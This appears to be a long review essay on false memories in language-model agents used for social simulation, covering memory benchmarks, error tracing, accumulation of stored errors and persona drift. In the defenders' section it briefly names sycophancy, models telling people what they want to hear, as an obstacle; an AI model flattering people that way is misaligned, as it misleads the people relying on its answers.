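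Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, warn that an agent might "recall" events it never experienced, with unexpected effects on the simulation. They argue that language models have no internal mechanism for checking whether their outputs are correct. This claim is too strong, given the internal signals found by Ferrando and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues. But the warning doesn't depend on the claim, because a model can have an internal check and still give a false reply, which leaves the researcher with false data.

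### From an invented job to a finding about the town

The fullest version of the critics' case is a review from October 2026. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, describe how a flaw in a language model can pass through four levels and end up in a scientific conclusion. In Ana's town, it might happen like this:

1. At the level of the model, the language model produces plausible text whether or not a source supports it.
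2. At the level of the agent, Ana tells the neighbour that Marco has started work at the mill, which is false.
3. At the level of interaction, the neighbour saves the news as a memory and passes it on, and three people apply to the mill.
4. At the level of aggregate results, the researcher counts the applications and concludes that people look for work where their friends have found it.

Everyone else responds sensibly to what Ana said, so the final count shows nothing odd. Park and colleagues traced news in Smallville by finding the conversation in which each character had heard it. The same check in this town would find such a conversation for everyone except Ana.

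Not every error grows as it passes through these levels. Taillandier and colleagues suggest corrupting a known share of the agents' memories and comparing the results with otherwise identical runs. The errors add up if doubling the share doubles the change in the results, but the simulation amplifies them if the change quadruples.

Errors can also make a simulation look too calm. Characters who started with different opinions may all drift towards the model's default answers, which the review proposes to track with

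homogenization = 1 − (variance of opinions now / variance at the start)

If the variance falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. A town like that would give nearly the same result in every run, and a researcher could easily mistake that stability for reliability.

Taillandier and colleagues propose these measures but report no values for them. They therefore show how a false recollection could reach a published finding, but not how often this happens.

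### The Fluency Fallacy

Somebody usually checks what the agents do before publication, but the review argues that people are bad at noticing the errors. It uses the term "Fluency Fallacy" for evaluators' inability to tell valid decisions from invalid ones when both come with fluent explanations. The idea builds on psychological research showing that people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth.

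To measure the fallacy, evaluators would rate how plausible each decision seems, from 0 to 1. Researchers would separately establish which decisions were valid, for example by checking them against the simulation's rules. The proposed index is

FF = 1 − AUC

AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen valid decision has a higher plausibility score than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. The same calculation works for recollections if "valid" means that Ana's record supports what she said. Here are some invented scores:

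| Ana's reply | Does the record support it? | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| "He's looking for work." | Yes | 0.8 |
| "I don't remember what else he said." | Yes | 0.4 |
| "Over lunch he told me about his sister's wedding." | No | 0.9 |
| "He started at the mill on Monday." | No | 0.6 |

Pairing each supported reply with each unsupported one gives four pairs. The supported reply scores higher in only one of them, at 0.8 against 0.6, so the AUC is 0.25 and the index is 0.75. An index of 0 would mean that the evaluators separated the two kinds perfectly, and 0.5 would mean that they did no better than chance. An index of 0.75 means that unsupported replies tend to seem more plausible than supported ones.

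Nobody has yet reported this index for real evaluators. Even a high value wouldn't show that fluency was to blame, since the evaluators might be careless or know too little about the town. One of the review's safeguards suggests a test in which evaluators judge only the log of actions and states, without the agents' explanations. A much lower index would then point to the explanations as the cause. This test needs adapting for false recollections, because Ana's lunch exists only in her words. Evaluators would have to compare her reply with the record and say whether the two agree, which Park and colleagues did not ask their evaluators to do.

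Some early evidence of the problem comes from a simulated environment called Emergence World. According to Taillandier and colleagues, agents there kept up plausible conversations while falsely claiming to have resources, an error that a ledger outside the model could have exposed.

### Why a correct total does not vindicate the individuals

A simulation can match a real group result while getting every individual wrong. Suppose that 50 of a real town's 100 residents want the mill to expand and 50 don't. A simulation that gave every resident the opposite opinion would also produce a 50–50 split. This counts against the reply, which a researcher might make, that individual errors don't matter if the group result matches reality.

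Different individual behaviour can produce the same group pattern, which modellers call equifinality. They traditionally deal with it by requiring a model to reproduce several patterns at once, such as the split in each street as well as in the whole town, and rejecting sets of rules that fail. Taillandier and colleagues argue that this works less well with language models, whose "rules" are spread across parameters that nobody can read.

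*Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B came closest to the real German election result, but the uncertainty in its internal links between personas and parties did not fully match German survey data.

A match can also come from the training data. A model trained on research about how rumours spread may reproduce the published pattern even though the simulated conversations did not cause it. A simulation can also reproduce a human pattern at the wrong strength. In one simulation of Reddit that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, agents followed the herd more strongly than people do.

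Taillandier and colleagues propose a test of whether the agents' interactions contribute to a group result. The researcher records how often the agents make each choice, then replaces them with stand-ins that never interact and choose at random with the same probabilities. If both versions give equivalent results, the conversations add nothing to what the choice probabilities already explain.

Suppose that each of 25 characters goes to a party in half the runs. Stand-ins that choose independently would produce between 8 and 17 guests about 96% of the time. If attendance varies as much in the original simulation, the characters' conversations have had no visible effect on it. But if nearly everyone comes in half the runs and nearly nobody in the others, the stand-ins can't reproduce the pattern, and interaction must matter. With only a few runs, noise could hide a real difference, so the review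 calls for a statistical test of whether the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

This test is useful, but it can't rule out false recollections in a simulation. The all-or-nothing attendance might come from a character who wrongly remembers that the host cancelled the party. The interaction would then be real, but a false memory would have caused it. If false memories instead make each character a little less likely to go out, the stand-ins will copy the distorted probabilities, and the two versions will agree.

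The review's other comparison, which is harder to pass, replaces the language model with a simple rule fitted to the same data about people. If the rule predicts the real group outcome equally well, the language model is "decorative complexity".

### How researchers check their simulations

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), the published version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, covers 35 studies in which simulated people interact. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, such as asking people whether the behaviour seemed believable or arguing that it resembled a known social pattern, and another seven relied mainly on such checks. In some studies, a language model judged the behaviour. Roughly half included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider progress over older agent-based models.

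Even an objective check may test the wrong thing. If researchers want to know how a recommendation algorithm changes what people share, showing that the agents' posts read like real posts is weak evidence that the simulation gives the right answer. By the same reasoning, researchers studying how rumours spread should check what agents claim to have heard.

Most of the 35 studies also rested on a single run. Cost is one reason. Larooij and Törnberg work through a simulation of 100 agents that would have cost about $5 per run with the cheapest OpenAI model in June 2025 and $100 with a more capable one. Testing ten values each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, or $5,000 and $100,000. (They give the second total as half a million dollars, which seems to be a slip.)

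One person classified all the studies, and practice may have improved since the search ended in March 2025. But the count supports the critics on one point. If fluent explanations mislead evaluators, many of these studies relied on the kind of evidence that fluency distorts most.

### Details that shift the result

The best evidence that invented detail can change a group result concerns personas rather than memories. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas with six open-weight models. The simplest contained only census-based facts such as age, sex, race and state. For the others, a model added more and more detail, from income and occupation to political views and hobbies, and finally a free-form description of the whole person. The researchers then had models answer survey questions and vote as these personas.

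The simulated 2024 US presidential election moved further from the real result as the model wrote more of each persona. With Llama 3.1 70B, personas based on census data came closest, while those the model described freely produced a Democratic victory in every state. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although those results were presumably in the training data. Personas with more invented detail also chose an environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one more often, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

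The descriptions may explain this, since they were full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. Each invented detail can be plausible on its own, as many people are proud of their community, but the details lean the same way, so they don't cancel out. With 1,000 simulated voters in a state, the random error in the vote share has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points. Adding more voters would reduce that error but would not remove a ten-point bias.

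The direction of the effect depends on the model. Li and colleagues found that another model, Yi-34B, leaned clearly to the right. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

True details can distort a simulation too. Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, built 500 personas from a US election survey and placed them on a simulated Twitter run by GPT-4o-mini. With full personas, almost no one followed a member of the other party, whereas on real Twitter 20–33% of partisan follows cross party lines. The researchers then removed each persona's lists of people and institutions it loved or hated, then its party identity, and finally its 2020 vote. Removing the lists and party identity from the model's instructions significantly increased ties between parties, but removing them only from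 the public profiles made little difference.

The University of Amsterdam team removed only statements that came from people's survey answers, so the experiment shows that the model is sensitive to persona text but doesn't show the effect of invented text. The team thinks the model treats each statement as an instruction to follow. If so, a false memory might have a similar effect. Once "I hate the mill owner" is in Ana's memory store, the model may act on it far more consistently than a person would, even if nothing happened to justify it.

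The layout of a persona can change how an agent behaves. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Agents run by GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often when their persona was written as a bulleted list than when the same content was written as a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

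Changing how the game's history was presented had only small effects, mostly below 10 percentage points. This is mildly reassuring about memory, but the history was accurate in every version. None of these studies planted a false memory and measured its effect on the group result, which is the experiment critics most need to support their case.

### What defenders reply

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept much of this criticism. They set a high standard, defining simulations as a way to generate "accurate and verifiable data" that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. Their summary for the ICML conference names five obstacles: diversity, bias, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), alienness and generalization. They consider all five tractable and think simulations are already good enough for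 pilot and exploratory studies.

They argue that researchers can measure errors instead of waiting for them to disappear. *Social science moves in silico*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes combining human and simulated subjects to gain statistical power. One simple way is to use the humans to correct the simulation. Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. Of 500 real people, 55% support it, while 60% of the simulations of those same 500 do. The simulation overstates support by 5 points in this group, so the corrected estimate is 57%. The correction also has sampling error, but researchers can calculate it.

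This answer works well for questions that researchers can also put to people, but less well for a policy or crisis that nobody has experienced, where a simulation would be most valuable. Anthis concedes in the Stanford article that simulated subjects don't generalise well to new settings. Hewitt, a researcher in the field, warns in another article (Stanford University, 2025) that simulations could do harm if people use them to replace human experiments or without proper validation.

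False recollections should be easier to measure than most of the five obstacles. A program can log everything that happens to Ana, which nobody can do for a real person, and researchers can compare what she says with the log. They could then report an error rate with their findings. That rate alone would not bound the error in the group result, because one false rumour may change the result more than a hundred invented memories of lunch.

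Ye and colleagues respond to a related defence, that every scientific method is sensitive to small choices. They agree, but point out that other fields have developed procedures for handling this sensitivity, and ask simulation researchers to do the same. They would require modest checks for exploratory studies, stronger ones for causal claims and the strongest for policy advice.

### Which uses the critics accept

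Taillandier and colleagues also grade uses by how much depends on the simulation being right:

| Use | Their verdict | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Games, training and participatory simulations | High practical value | Safeguards against false information |
| Exploring possible explanations | Defensible under conditions | The same pattern across repeated runs, rewordings and different models, and a prediction to test on people |
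| Explaining causes | Only with the language model as a limited part of a rule-based simulation | Validation at several levels, and a better result than simple rules give |
| Precise forecasts, such as election results | Unsupported by current methods | – |

Critics and defenders of simulation disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Larooij and Törnberg conclude by recommending simulations for early theorising, much as Anthis and colleagues do. The two sides disagree mainly over whether, and how soon, a simulation can confirm anything about people.

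The ranking also resolves much of the disagreement with those who welcome invention. Critics need not object to their best example, the grandmother who taught Ana to bake, when it appears in a game. A researcher could even let Ana invent freely for players but exclude her from a study, since the verdict depends on how the character is used.

But the ranking leaves some problems unsolved even in games. The safeguards in the review are mainly meant to stop players and students from learning false things about the world. A simulated patient could describe its illness accurately and still contradict what it said about its symptoms a week earlier, which would make it a poor patient to practise on.

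The question is harder to settle for exploratory research. A critic can object that even the useful hallucinations in Diamond and Banerjee's simulation became assumptions that no researcher chose. The review's conditions would catch an invention that appears in one run and not the next, but not one that every model makes. If models from several companies have learned from stories in which grandmothers teach baking, simulated bakers will have such grandmothers in every run, wording and model. A researcher might then conclude that trades pass down through families, when the simulation had only repeated a convention of fiction.

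The review requires a testable prediction, and testing the conclusion on real bakers would expose the mistake. An easier step would be to save each invented memory, label it as invented, and rerun the simulation with half of the bakers trained at cookery school. If the finding about families disappears, it depended on the grandmothers.

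## At which step do false memories enter?

Suppose Ana tells the neighbour that Marco has started a new job when he hasn't. Her memory store may have contained a false entry, the search may have missed the true one, or the model may have had the right memories in its prompt and written something else. People who build memory systems tend to suspect the store or the search, whereas on the training view, the fault lies in the model that composes the reply.

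Since late 2025, researchers have tested these steps separately, mostly on assistants that remember facts about their users. The memory system causes a large share of the wrong answers, and it caused most of them in one study that traced errors to their source. But much cleaner memory stores have barely reduced the share of false answers.

### Four faults in a memory system

According to the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, memory hallucinations happen when an agent trusts its memory without checking it, and so acts on outdated, fabricated or mixed-up entries. The survey gives four causes, which would affect Ana differently.

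Her initial memories may be poor. If her opening persona doesn't mention her parents, the model has to assume an answer when somebody asks about them, and may give her a father who was also a baker. Biases about gender or nationality can enter in the same way, before the simulation starts.

Retrieval may return entries that only look relevant. Suppose Ana's store has an entry from last year in which Marco talked at the market about his job at the sawmill. A question about what Marco said at the market resembles that entry more than it resembles "Marco is looking for work", so Ana may report that he works at the sawmill. *MemFail* (2026) gives a real example, about a woman who writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The search returned an entry about writing them on "certain visits to places" and another about her postcard collection. When asked whether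 she would write one from a distant resort, the model answered "maybe" instead of "no".

The system may also delete or merge the wrong entries. It might delete the entry about Marco's search for work as unimportant. Or it might merge "Marco is looking for work" and "Marco's cousin started at the mill" into "Marco started at the mill". The survey warns that entries can look alike but differ in an important detail.

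Finally, the system may lose information when it writes a summary. "Ana and Marco talked about his work" keeps the topic of their conversation but omits that he has no job. If Ana later says that his job is going well, her reply is false but consistent with the summary.

A better search could fix the sawmill error, because the true entry is still in the store. It could not undo the bad merge or the vague summary unless the system had kept the original text.

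### What HaluMem measured

The survey doesn't estimate how often each fault occurs. *HaluMem*, first released in November 2025 and revised in January 2026, tests three steps separately: extracting memories from a conversation, updating them, and answering questions.

The researchers created 20 synthetic users, each with a persona and 10 to 20 years of life events, and generated their conversations with an AI assistant. They annotated these conversations with 14,948 "memory points" (short statements that a memory system should handle correctly) and wrote 3,467 questions. About 46% of the questions are about something nobody mentioned or contain a false premise. Eight people checked a sample of 700 sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

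The shorter of the two versions has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. The longer one has about a million because the researchers added irrelevant exchanges about general knowledge and mathematics.

The main measures are:

- **Recall** is the share of the memory points due for extraction that the system stored correctly.
- **Accuracy** is the average score of everything the system stored, where unsupported entries lower the score.
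- **False memory resistance** is the share of distractors that the system left out. A distractor is a false statement about the user that the assistant makes and the user doesn't confirm.
- **Omission rate** is the share of required updates that the system never made or, for questions, the share that went unanswered because a memory was missing.

These are the results for the shorter version:

| System | Recall | Accuracy | False memory resistance | Updates omitted | Answers correct | Answers false |
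|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 75.2% | 54.7% | 19.3% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% |

The researchers could not test extraction in Zep because its interface doesn't list all the memories from a session.

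Accuracy was below 62% for every system that could be measured. Entries that corresponded to a memory point scored between 86% and 92%, while the published counts imply that the remaining entries averaged below 15% in every system. Most of the inaccuracy therefore came from extra entries that matched none of the facts the system was supposed to store.

Every system except MemOS missed more than half of the updates. They made a wrong update at most 1.2% of the time, but they had few chances to make one, because a system that never stored "Marco is looking for work" has nothing to change when he finds a job.

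### Storing more lets in more false memories

MemOS had the highest recall and the lowest resistance to false memories. The shorter and longer versions contained the same personal conversations and the same 2,648 distractors, but MemOS stored 71,793 entries in the shorter version and 99,462 in the longer one. Its recall rose from 74.07% to 81.90%, while its false memory resistance fell from 44.94% to 28.85%, which means it stored about 1,460 distractors in the shorter version and about 1,880 in the longer one.

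Any system that turns conversation into memories can save statements too readily or not readily enough. If the neighbour remarks that Ana has always been fond of Marco's sister, and Ana says nothing, a system that saves too readily will store this as a fact about Ana. A stricter system won't, but it may also miss Marco's passing remark that he is out of work. A system that stored nothing would resist every false memory. Mem0 came close to this in the longer version, with 87.65% resistance and 3.23% recall.

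MemOS's extra false entries only slightly worsened its answers. Correct answers fell from 67.2% to 64.4%, and false ones rose from 15.2% to 16.6%. Most of the distractors it stored were probably irrelevant to the questions. A character who talks freely about her life might use them more often.

Mem0's recall collapsed between the shorter version and the longer one, and its correct answers fell from 53% to 28%. Its false answers also fell slightly, from 19% to 17%, while unanswered questions rose from 28% to 55%. GPT-4o, which composed the answers for every system, evidently declined to answer in most cases when its prompt lacked the necessary memory. This suggests that a model does not always invent something when the record has a gap, at least when it is answering as an assistant.

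Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, got the opposite result with memories stored only in a model's parameters. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on each user's history, then questioned it with no written memories in the prompt. When they repeated questions 80 sessions later, correct answers had fallen from 59.9% to 32.4%, while false answers had risen from 33.0% to 54.7% and unanswered questions only from 7.1% to 12.9%. Fang and colleagues suggest that a model can detect when a written list lacks an entry, but has no list to check when the memories are in its parameters. If so, a written store helps Ana even when it doesn't contain the answer.

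### How far to trust these numbers

*HaluMem* tests how well assistants remember their users, and what those users say about themselves is true by design. A character's memory store may also contain things the character said, including details that the model invented. An assistant loses little by admitting that it doesn't know a user's salary, but a player expects Ana to know what she did on Tuesday. The test may therefore underestimate how often a model would invent memories for a character.

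GPT-4o both wrote the answers and graded them. Fang and colleagues, who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, found problems with both the grading and the reference answers. They examined 97 questions that all five of their main methods had failed, all about changed facts or combinations of facts. For 34% of these questions, the benchmark's cited evidence did not fully support the reference answer. For another 11%, at least one method had stated the reference answer word for word, but the judge had marked it wrong.

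*HaluMem* also has a conflict of interest. Six of its nine authors work at MemTensor, which develops the top scorer, MemOS, and seven co-wrote the paper that introduced MemOS. MemTensor has since built into MemOS the memory-extraction model that Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *MemReader*. *HaluMem* does report that MemOS resists false memories poorly, but its ranking still needs an independent rerun, and later papers haven't clearly provided one. For example, *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reuses *HaluMem*'s scores for the older systems instead of testing them again.

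The most important limit for Ana is that *HaluMem* doesn't score retrieval separately. The researchers left retrieval out because searching a memory store rarely involves generating text. When a system stored the right memory but gave a false answer, the published scores don't show whether the search missed the memory or the model misused it.

### Cleaner stores, similar answers

Systems released in 2026 have improved on the original results. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.10% correct answers on the shorter version and 70.75% on the longer one, both above the original ceiling of 70%.

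Cleaning up the store should greatly reduce false answers if they come mainly from false entries. Two newer systems, ProMem from *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) and Ha and colleagues' MemGuard, provide a rough test of this.

| System | Accuracy of stored entries | Answers correct | Answers false |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 59.6% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| ProMem | 94.7% | 63.4% | 17.4% |
| MemGuard | 89.5% | 59.5% | 16.3% |

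Both stores were far more accurate than MemOS's, yet the rate of false answers was slightly higher. The comparison isn't exact, since MemGuard used GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model than the GPT-4o used with MemOS. But poor retrieval doesn't seem to explain the false answers either. Ha and colleagues compared what MemGuard retrieved with the memories each question required, and found retrieval was about 90% accurate. Since 59.5% of answers were correct, many of the failures must have occurred when the right memories were already in the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't control how the model uses the memories it receives.

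### Giving the model the right memories

A more direct test is to replace parts of the memory system with perfect versions. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) does this in stages. The agent first answers with its own store and search. The researchers then replace the search with one that always finds the best entries in the agent's store. Finally, they bypass the store and put the relevant parts of the original history in the prompt.

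Suppose Ana answers 50 of 100 questions correctly with her own memory system, 65 with perfect search and 85 with the original history. Of the 50 failures, search then accounts for 15 and the contents of the memory store account for 20. The model accounts for the other 15, because it answered wrongly even when given the evidence.

Fang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 1,438 *HaluMem* questions about eight of the users. In one condition, the 9-billion-parameter model received five entries from a search modelled on MemOS, and in another it received the benchmark's own correct memory points.

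| Kind of question | Five retrieved entries | Correct memories |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 33.8% | 74.3% |
| Fact that has changed | 26.6% | 57.4% |
| Several facts combined | 10.1% | 40.5% |
| Applying a known preference | 22.5% | 34.4% |
| False premise | 58.6% | 77.3% |
| Never mentioned | 89.1% | 77.0% |
| All questions | 47.8% | 64.0% |

With correct memories, the model more than doubled its score on simple facts, which is good evidence for the builders' view. But it still failed 36% of all questions. Some of those failures are grading errors. A better memory store could not prevent the rest, though a stronger model would presumably reduce them.

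When the model received the correct memories, it scored lower on questions about things nobody had mentioned. The true facts seem to have made it more likely to answer questions it should have declined, as plain retrieval did for Tang and colleagues' characters from novels. If Ana's prompt contained everything she knew about Marco, she might be more likely to invent a name for his sister.

Having a memory in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) examined 722 cases in which an assistant using Mem0 could state a user's preference but failed to apply it. Some failures remained even when the researchers put the preference itself in the prompt, for example that the user had a pollen allergy. The paper attributes these remaining failures to the underlying model.

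Agents seem to contradict the prompt outright less often. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) describes hallucination as rare, but it counts only answers that directly contradict the memories the system retrieved. It doesn't count details that an agent adds, such as the announcement that Isabella invented in Smallville.

### Tracing individual failures

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that remembered conversations that included images. It got 467 of 1,711 questions wrong. For each failure, they replaced the output of one step at a time with a correct version and checked whether the answer became correct. This identified the faulty step in 394 of the failures. Of these, 34% came from retrieving memories, 18% from writing them, 10% from updating them, and the remaining 38% from the model that composed the answer.

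These proportions depend on the memory system. For *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded every operation in four systems and traced 160 failures by hand. One system searched the raw conversation, so it had no extraction step that could fail. Another kept its whole memory in the prompt and had no retrieval errors. Mem0's failures more often began when it extracted or updated memories. It tended to keep the gist and lose the details, and some updates changed an entry's date but not its content. Such an update could change the date of Ana's Tuesday meeting with Marco to Thursday, and she would then tell the neighbour that she had just seen him. All four systems also made errors when composing the answer, even with the relevant memories in the prompt.

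Ha and colleagues' results seem to point much more strongly to the memory system. On *LoCoMo*, an older test of memory for long conversations, they traced 63.8% of errors to retrieval when the conversation contained the answer. When it did not, and the system should have abstained, they traced 97.7% of errors to writing memories.

The second figure is weaker evidence about the model than it appears, because Ha and colleagues assign each error to the earliest step that failed. If an unsupported entry made a question look answerable, they count a writing error, even if a more careful model would have noticed how weak the entry was. Jiang and colleagues also look for the earliest fault, but when the model invents an answer to a question that the conversation never addressed, they count an answering error. The same reply from Ana about Marco's sister could therefore be a writing error in one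 study and an answering error in the other.

Tracing studies also count false answers together with other failures. An assistant that says "I don't know" because its search missed an entry has failed without recalling anything false. Jiang and colleagues' 62% for the memory system is therefore a share of all failures, and the share of false recollections that begin there may differ. The Mem0 results suggest that missing memories often lead to abstention, so the model's share of false recollections could well be higher than its 38% share of all failures.

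### When the false memory is in the store

Jiang and colleagues also planted errors in the memory of a larger version of their assistant. For questions it had answered correctly, they altered the relevant entries and compared the results with those from a harmless reordering of the same sentences.

| Change to the memory | Wrong answers after the change | Wrong answers after a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
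| A plausible wrong value replaces the fact | 45% | 2% |
| The fact is missing from the entry | 28% | 3% |
| The search misses the right entry | 45% | – |
| Two look-alike entries join the right one | 8% | 8% |

The last row shows that entries that only look relevant did no measurable harm in this test as long as the right entry was also in the prompt, which qualifies the survey's warning about them. If that holds for Ana, the old entry about the sawmill will mislead her mainly when it appears in the prompt instead of the one about Marco looking for work.

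A wrong value in the store raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other evidence there contained the correct fact, but by only 10 points when some did. A character's private memories are likely to be more vulnerable, since an event such as Ana's conversation with Marco may appear in only one entry.

When a planted wrong value led to a wrong answer, the assistant quoted the altered entry as evidence 97% of the time. The model was using its memory as the designers intended. If a bad merge has left "Marco started at the mill" in Ana's store, her reply about his new job will agree with everything in her prompt. Her memory store would fully support the reply, so someone could discover the error only by comparing the reply with a separate log of what happened in the town.

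## Do false recollections build up and spread?

Many simulations save conversations as memories. If Ana invents a lunch in one reply, the simulation adds it to the memories that her later replies depend on.

Researchers have shown that stored errors can accumulate in agents that carry out tasks such as driving. For simulated people, the evidence is mixed and comes mostly from single runs and anecdotes.

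### How an invention becomes evidence

In a town built like Smallville, the loop could run like this:

1. On Thursday, Ana tells the neighbour that Marco talked about his sister's wedding over lunch.
2. The software saves the conversation. The entry "Ana told the neighbour about the wedding of Marco's sister" is accurate, because she did say so.
3. On Saturday, somebody asks Ana about Marco's family. The search returns Thursday's entry, and the model uses it as evidence that there was a wedding.
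4. That night, the model writes the reflection "Marco is close to his family" and cites the entry. The reflection doesn't mention the lunch, so deleting the lunch later would leave the reflection in place.
5. The neighbour tells the priest, who asks Ana what she gave the couple. Ana's store now has an entry in which someone else mentions the wedding, which looks like independent confirmation.

The damage happens between the second and third steps, when the system starts treating a record of something Ana said as a record of something that happened. It can also easily drop the words "Ana told the neighbour" when it shortens an entry.

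Smallville's software would speed this up slightly, because retrieving a memory resets its recency score. Ana is therefore more likely to retrieve a false memory she has just repeated than a true one of the same age that she hasn't retrieved.

### What a 1% error rate adds up to

Suppose that each new entry has a 1% chance of being false, whatever happened with the others. The chance of at least one false entry after 100 writes is

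1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

After 300 writes it is 95%. In a town of 25 characters with 100 entries each, we should expect about 25 false entries.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. If one character in ten had a 10% error rate and the rest had none, the average would still be 1%. But after 100 writes each, only about 10% of the characters would have any false entries, and each of those would have about ten. The calculation also leaves out whether the software retrieves a false entry and whether anything corrects it.

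Most importantly, it leaves out how false entries lead to more false entries. Suppose each one leads on average to *r* more. If *r* is below 1, each original error grows to an average total of 1/(1 − *r*) false entries, including itself, which is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until something stops it. No published estimate of *r* for simulated people seems to exist.

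A test of whether false recollections build up has to follow a simulation over time. Taillandier and colleagues point out that errors can grow at every step even when doubling the initial error only doubles the final one. Corrupting different shares of the agents' memories and comparing the end results would therefore miss this growth.

### Stored errors in agents that do tasks

The best experiment on stored errors is in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied three agents, mostly run by GPT-4o-mini, that answered questions about health records, planned a car's path or identified attacks on a network. Each agent retrieved the past cases most similar to the current one and used them as examples. The researchers varied which finished cases went into memory.

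| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates. Agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, and the difference was clear for two of them. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent tended to produce an output similar to the stored one, even if the stored one was wrong.

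To isolate the effect of the errors, the researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved cases but replaced its own past answers with correct ones. When the agent saved everything, the gap between the two versions widened as the run went on. With the strict check, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own checked answers than with the correct ones. So errors do build up in these agents, but that depends on what the designers allow into memory.

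An error can also return after being deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". An agent draws a wrong rule from its experience, acts on it, and later draws the same rule again from the record of those actions. Deleting Ana's reflection about Marco's family, for example, would not remove the entry about her buying a wedding present, and the agent could infer the wedding again from that entry the next time it reflects.

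Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored only records of what they had done with agents that also stored the rules they had inferred. They tested three models on household chores in a text game, online shopping and simple science experiments. Adding the rules lowered the success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task type. Llama-4-Scout's rate fell from 20.0% to 7.2% on the science tasks, while Gemma-4-31B's rose from 51.7% to 56.3%. The researchers also found associations between earlier and later rules, which they describe as consistent with error reproduction, but these don't show that one rule caused the next.

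Smallville's reflections are inferred conclusions of this kind, so the result is a reason to worry about them. But the agents tested use memory to decide how to do something, and a bad method often fails visibly, while Ana's false belief in a wedding causes no such failure.

### Persona drift

A character can also change without any false memories. In persona drift, an agent's speech and behaviour gradually depart from its assigned persona.

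In 2024, Li and colleagues found significant persona drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). They suggested that the persona at the start of the prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. In 2025, Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for staying consistent with a persona, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

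Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which a simulated student with ADHD told a friend about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B took turns playing the student. After every four turns, all four models rated the latest messages on 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54. Some students received reminders that the friend could not see.

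| Reminder | Score after 4 turns | Score after 28 turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The whole persona again | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| An instruction naming the behaviours to correct | 26.6 | 18.9 |

In these rows, the first two kinds of reminder came on a fixed schedule. Sending them only when the score had moved too far worked no better overall. A separate model wrote the last kind from the latest ratings, and only after the score had moved too far. These reminders slowed the later decline by 87%, though the researchers call this result exploratory.

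The large fall may overstate how far the students drifted from their personas. The raters saw only the last four messages, so a student who had moved from a chaotic lesson to calmer subjects would score lower without contradicting anything. A real student's score might fall too, and the study compared each persona only with its own earlier behaviour.

Leins and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models keep describing a persona correctly when asked about it directly, even as their spontaneous behaviour drifts. An interview like the ones in Smallville could therefore miss the change.

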